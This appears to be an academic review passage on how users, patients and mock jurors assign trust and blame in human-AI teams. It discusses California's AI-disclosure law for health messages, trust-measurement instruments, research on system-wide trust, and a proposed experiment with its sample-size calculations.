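Legislators can decide which of these cues users see. California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to label messages about a patient's clinical information if generative AI produced them (California Legislature, 2024). The message must also explain how to reach a human. The notice must stay on screen throughout a video, and it must come at both the start and end of an audio message.

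The labelling requirement does not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. While the bill was still under discussion, the Medical Board of California (2024) described this exemption as a recent amendment covering written communications. The exemption in the final law, the California Health and Safety Code's *Section § 1339.75*, covers "a communication", without the word "written". The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the labelling rule as existing law in August 2026.

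Suppose an AI drafts a message telling a patient that her test results are normal. If the clinic sends it without review, it labels the message as AI-written, but it can leave the label off if a nurse reads and approves the draft first. The patient then can't tell whether the nurse or the AI wrote an unlabelled message. If she judges by visible roles, she will hold the nurse or the clinic responsible for the whole message.

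The California law is about disclosure and doesn't settle who is liable for a wrong message. It also covers a human reviewing an AI, the reverse of the student's session. But it is a good example of authorisation replacing another cue. Under the law, human review removes the need to mention the AI, whereas the participants in Schaffernak and colleagues' experiments wanted to know how the doctor had used it.

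### Why order mattered to jurors and initiative did not matter to students

Order has the best support of the three features. It affected mock jurors' verdicts and the trust of people imagining themselves as patients. Authority affects how responsible people feel once they have no real alternative, but neither the radiology nor the course-planning experiment varied it. The radiologist and the advisor, Sophia, always had the final say. The course-planning experiment tested initiative most directly, by comparing checks the advisor started with automatic ones, and found no significant difference.

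The most likely reason is that the two experiments differed in how much they changed the human's own work. When the radiologist read the scan beforehand, jurors also learned that he had examined it and formed his own view. Participants who saw Sophia ask for the check, instead of receiving it automatically, learned only that she had thought to ask. In both AI sessions, they could already see that she had missed the invalid course on her own.

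Requesting a check can also look either careful or weak, so opposite reactions to Sophia may have cancelled out. People have less reason to think badly of a radiologist for an extra reading of a scan.

The outcomes also differed. The student got a valid schedule, while the jurors had to decide whether a radiologist had met his duty to a patient with brain damage, which gave them good reason to examine how he had worked. This can't be the whole explanation, because the imagined patients in Germany had suffered no harm from a mistake and still cared about order. But they were responding to a possible threat to the doctor's judgement, and who started the check makes little difference to that threat when Sophia had already made her plan.

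Sample size may also partly explain the different results. The juror experiment had about 140 people in each group, while the course-planning experiment averaged about 26 per session. But the course-planning experiment's Bayesian tests leaned toward initiative having no effect.

If people look for independent judgement, letting advisors choose when to run the assistant would do little to improve how students see them. Having each advisor write down his own verdict on a plan before the assistant's flag appears might do more, and it would also leave a record of every time he was wrong.

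## Whether trust ratings, blame ratings and verdicts measure the same thing

The jurors gave verdicts on a duty of care, while the course-planning participants rated trust, so the studies may disagree partly because the researchers asked different questions.

Most of the evidence comes from five kinds of question:

| Instrument | Sample question | Who is judged | What the answers can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
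| Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory (METI) | Is the expert closer to "competent" or "incompetent"? | The expert | Whether a low score means the expert was at fault |
| Parallel trust items | Do you agree that "I can trust the information presented by the advisor"? | Advisor, AI and team, separately | Who should have caught the mistake |
| Responsibility slider | Which of the two teammates was more responsible? | Two teammates, on one scale | Whether both deserve a lot of blame or neither does |
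| Verdict | Did the radiologist meet his duty of care? | The radiologist | How strongly the juror feels, or any blame for the AI |
| Fault percentages | How much of the fault belongs to each party? | Several parties, adding up to 100% | How much fault there was in total |

### Low trust without any fault

Because trust looks forward and blame looks back, a low trust rating doesn't have to imply any fault.

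Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, developed the METI for judging unfamiliar experts online. It uses 14 pairs of opposite adjectives to measure expertise (six pairs), integrity (four) and benevolence (four). In one test, 137 people rated six people who might have written a blog entry about neurology. A medical student in his third semester, who had done nothing wrong, averaged 3.80 out of 7 for expertise, compared with 6.37 for a professor. A neurologist who had reportedly withheld inconvenient findings averaged 4.75 for expertise, higher than the student, but only 2.40 for integrity.

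A low score can therefore reflect inexperience or misconduct, and the subscales help distinguish the two. They aren't fully separate, though. Hendriks and colleagues found that people who learned of one bad quality also lowered their ratings of the other qualities.

In the course-planning experiment, the mistake lowered Sophia's expertise rating by about 0.8 points and her other two ratings by a little over 0.4 each. This looks more like doubt about her competence than moral criticism, so it is weaker evidence about responsibility.

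The METI includes the pair "responsible–irresponsible", but as one of four benevolence items, with "moral", "ethical" and "considerate". Alongside those words, "responsible" probably describes a conscientious person, not someone answerable for a particular error. Kim and colleagues averaged all four pairs and used the METI only for the advisor.

Trust can even rise when someone admits a fault. *No harm in being self-corrective* reports that the public found researchers more trustworthy when they criticised their own work and planned to do better.

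### Rating the advisor, the AI and the team

The parallel trust items come from *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* (Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter, 2024). In that study, 1,183 people in German-speaking countries imagined seeing a doctor, a doctor supported by an AI, or a chatbot alone, then rated statements such as "I have a good feeling when relying on the diagnosis decision." They trusted the doctor alone most and the chatbot least.

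Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that people can judge humans, AI systems and combinations of the two separately. But Riedl and colleagues described each in a different consultation, so they didn't test whether someone watching one session can judge its participants separately. Their chatbot also treated patients by itself, while the student never relies on the assistant in that way, and she may not be sure what a "good feeling" about relying on it would mean.

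Riedl and colleagues measured distrust separately from trust because some research suggests that the two aren't simply opposites. If so, an AI that catches a mistake might make a wary student less suspicious without earning her trust. The course-planning experiment had no questions about distrust, so it couldn't have detected this effect.

Ratings of the team are also hard to interpret. Suppose a student's trust in the advisor falls from 6 to 5 after a mistake, while her trust in the AI stays at 5. If she rates the team by averaging the two, her trust in the team falls from 5.5 to 5. The lower team rating in the course-planning experiment may therefore reflect only lower trust in Sophia after her mistake, not less confidence in how she and the AI worked together.

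### Whether one failure lowers trust in everything

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long debated a similar problem. When one part of a system fails, people may lose trust only in that part (component-specific trust) or in the other parts too (system-wide trust).

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) traces the debate to experiments by Lee and Moray in the 1990s. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. They lost trust only in the one that failed.

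Later experiments favoured system-wide trust. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to form one overall estimate for both. Because the worse aid made up half of that system, *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight aids, one that was right 70% of the time and seven that were always right. The bad aid still made people depend less on the good ones, and its false alarms did more harm than its misses.

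Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, found the same pattern with imagined failures. In one experiment, 120 people imagined a trip in a rental car, and some read that its low-fuel light had come on by mistake. Those who did also lost trust in the car's other devices, including the brakes and power steering. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust.

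A loss of trust can also spread from machines to people. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, asked 392 people in India and the United States to imagine a flight. When the automation for the oxygen masks failed, participants had less trust in the plane's other devices and in a group that included the pilots, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. Some of this is reasonable, since a faulty mask may be a sign of poor maintenance, but the flight attendants could hardly be responsible for the failure. A drop in trust is therefore weak evidence that people hold someone responsible.

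This kind of spreading doesn't explain the course-planning results well, because trust fell for Sophia but not for the AI. An experiment by Lopez and colleagues suggests why. They had 82 students use a simulated smart home in which the lighting controls for one room became unreliable. Trust changed for every room when one voice assistant ran all four, but it fell only for the unreliable room when each had its own named voice. Sophia and her assistant were at least as easy to tell apart as those voices.

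In both versions of the smart home, however, students cut back only on the unreliable controls. In the single-voice version, the failure affected how they rated the other rooms but not how they used them. Researchers who measured only trust would have overestimated the failure's practical effect.

Research on human-AI teams has started to examine how trust and distrust spread. For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams that included an AI. Teammates can influence one another's opinions as they work, whereas the student usually watches one session alone.

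### The same ratings scored in two ways

When people have to divide a fixed total, giving one party more means giving another less. Suppose a student rates each party's blame for a missed error on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns convert her ratings into shares of the total. All the numbers are invented.

| Who missed the error | Blame for advisor | Blame for checker | Advisor's share | Checker's share |
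|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor working alone | 60 | – | 100% | – |
| Advisor and a human checker | 60 | 60 | 50% | 50% |
| Advisor and an AI | 60 | 40 | 60% | 40% |
| Advisor and an AI, with a very obscure rule | 30 | 20 | 60% | 40% |

The student blames the advisor equally in the first three rows, but his share of the blame ranges from 50% to 100%. Replacing the human checker with an AI raises his share by 10 points only because she blames the AI less. The shift in Nyilasy and colleagues' loan experiments was about this size. In the last row, she blames both parties half as much, so their shares don't change.

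Separate scales avoid these problems, but they don't settle how to split the cost of an extra semester, since the student can reasonably give the advisor, the AI and the university 90 points each. Fault percentages provide a split, as long as the list includes every relevant party.

Nguyen and colleagues first asked mock jurors to answer true or false to whether each party had any fault, so finding one party at fault did not limit the fault they could find in another. The jurors then assigned each party a percentage of the fault. These percentages were more reliable as a ranking than as exact amounts. When a juror's earlier answers implied that one party was more blameworthy than another, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when the answers put two parties on the same level, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time.

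### What a verdict leaves out

A verdict on one defendant leaves out the AI and reduces each juror's opinion to a yes or no. A juror who finds against the radiologist with great reluctance counts the same as one who does so without hesitation.

This makes verdicts hard to compare with ratings. When the radiologist overruled a correct AI flag, 73% of jurors sided with the patient, who had a brain bleed, up from 56% without AI. Suppose each juror blames the radiologist to some degree and finds against them if that blame passes a threshold. If blame follows a bell curve across jurors, the rise corresponds to a shift of about 0.45 standard deviations, similar to many of the shifts in the loan experiments.

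A small change in verdicts doesn't necessarily mean a small change in blame, because when most jurors already agree, few are left to change their verdict. If 95% of jurors already sided with the patient, for example, an increase in blame of 0.45 standard deviations would raise that share only to about 98%.

### An experiment that could separate the four views

A better experiment would ask users directly who should have known about an error and who should have checked for it. Participants would play the student, watch one session, and then read a letter from the university that quotes the degree rule and explains what went wrong. They would rate the advisor, the AI and the university separately, from 0 to 100, on four questions:

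- How far should this party have known that the course was invalid?
- How far should it have checked?
- How much credit does it deserve for anything that went right?
- How much blame does it deserve for anything that went wrong?

Participants could also answer "doesn't apply". They would then divide 100 points of responsibility among the three and rate their trust in each. Because the same people would answer in every format, researchers could see how much of any disagreement comes from the format.

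The sessions would vary in four ways:

- **Error:** the AI catches the advisor's error, the advisor overrules a correct flag, or both miss the error.
- **Accuracy:** participants learn that the AI's verdicts are right 95% or 60% of the time.
- **Initiative:** the advisor asks for the check, or it runs automatically.
- **Final authority:** the advisor or the AI decides whether the plan goes out.

An advisor can't overrule an AI that has the final say, so there are 20 versions instead of 24. Three more would be useful. In two, the advisor works alone and either catches the error or misses it. The third repeats a version in which both the advisor and the AI miss the error, but the software is called a "degree-rule checker" and AI is never mentioned.

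The four views predict different results:

| Comparison | Visible roles | Actual influence | Human advisor | AI also responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for a caught error | More for the AI if the check is automatic | Much for the AI, whoever starts the check | Mostly for the advisor | Some for both |
| Joint miss: automatic check instead of advisor-invoked | AI's blame rises | No change | Little change | AI gets blame in both |
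| Joint miss: AI has the final say instead of the advisor | Blame moves to the AI | Little change | Advisor still gets the most | AI's blame rises |
| Joint miss: accurate AI instead of a poor one | No change | Advisor's blame falls | Little change | AI's blame rises |
| Joint miss: "rule checker" instead of "AI" | No change | No change | No change | Software's blame falls |

The influence view's prediction about accuracy follows from ResQu. The pivotality model predicts no change, as long as the advisor would have acted on a flag.

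Cases where the advisor overrules a flag would help to separate knowing from checking. An advisor who looks up the rule, misreads it and rejects the flag has checked, but he still should have known. If participants rate him the same on both questions, they may not distinguish knowing from checking, and "epistemic responsibility" may be too fine a concept to measure with a questionnaire.

If the human-centred view is right, the advisor should get much more blame than the AI in every kind of joint miss, and most of the changes in the table should be small. An experiment with too few people could give the same impression.

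### How many people it would take

To compare the averages of two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the true difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group needs 63 people for a difference of 0.5 and 252 for a difference of 0.25. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of people.

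Kim and colleagues calculated that they needed 158 participants to detect a medium-sized interaction between the advisor's mistakes and the type of check. Detecting an interaction half as large would have required more than 600.

The proposed experiment would need 1,449 participants, 63 for each of its 23 versions. The comparison of automatic and advisor-invoked checks across all the joint misses would have 252 people on each side, enough to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, or about 6 points on the 100-point scale if the standard deviation is 25. The "rule checker" comparison would have only 63 people on each side, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Detecting differences half as large in every comparison would take about 5,800 participants.

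Researchers could recruit fewer people by having each one judge several sessions, as Riedl and colleagues did with 12 imagined consultations per person. But someone who sees an automatic check right after one the advisor started will probably guess that the difference is supposed to matter. A real student sees only her own session and may never think about who started the check.
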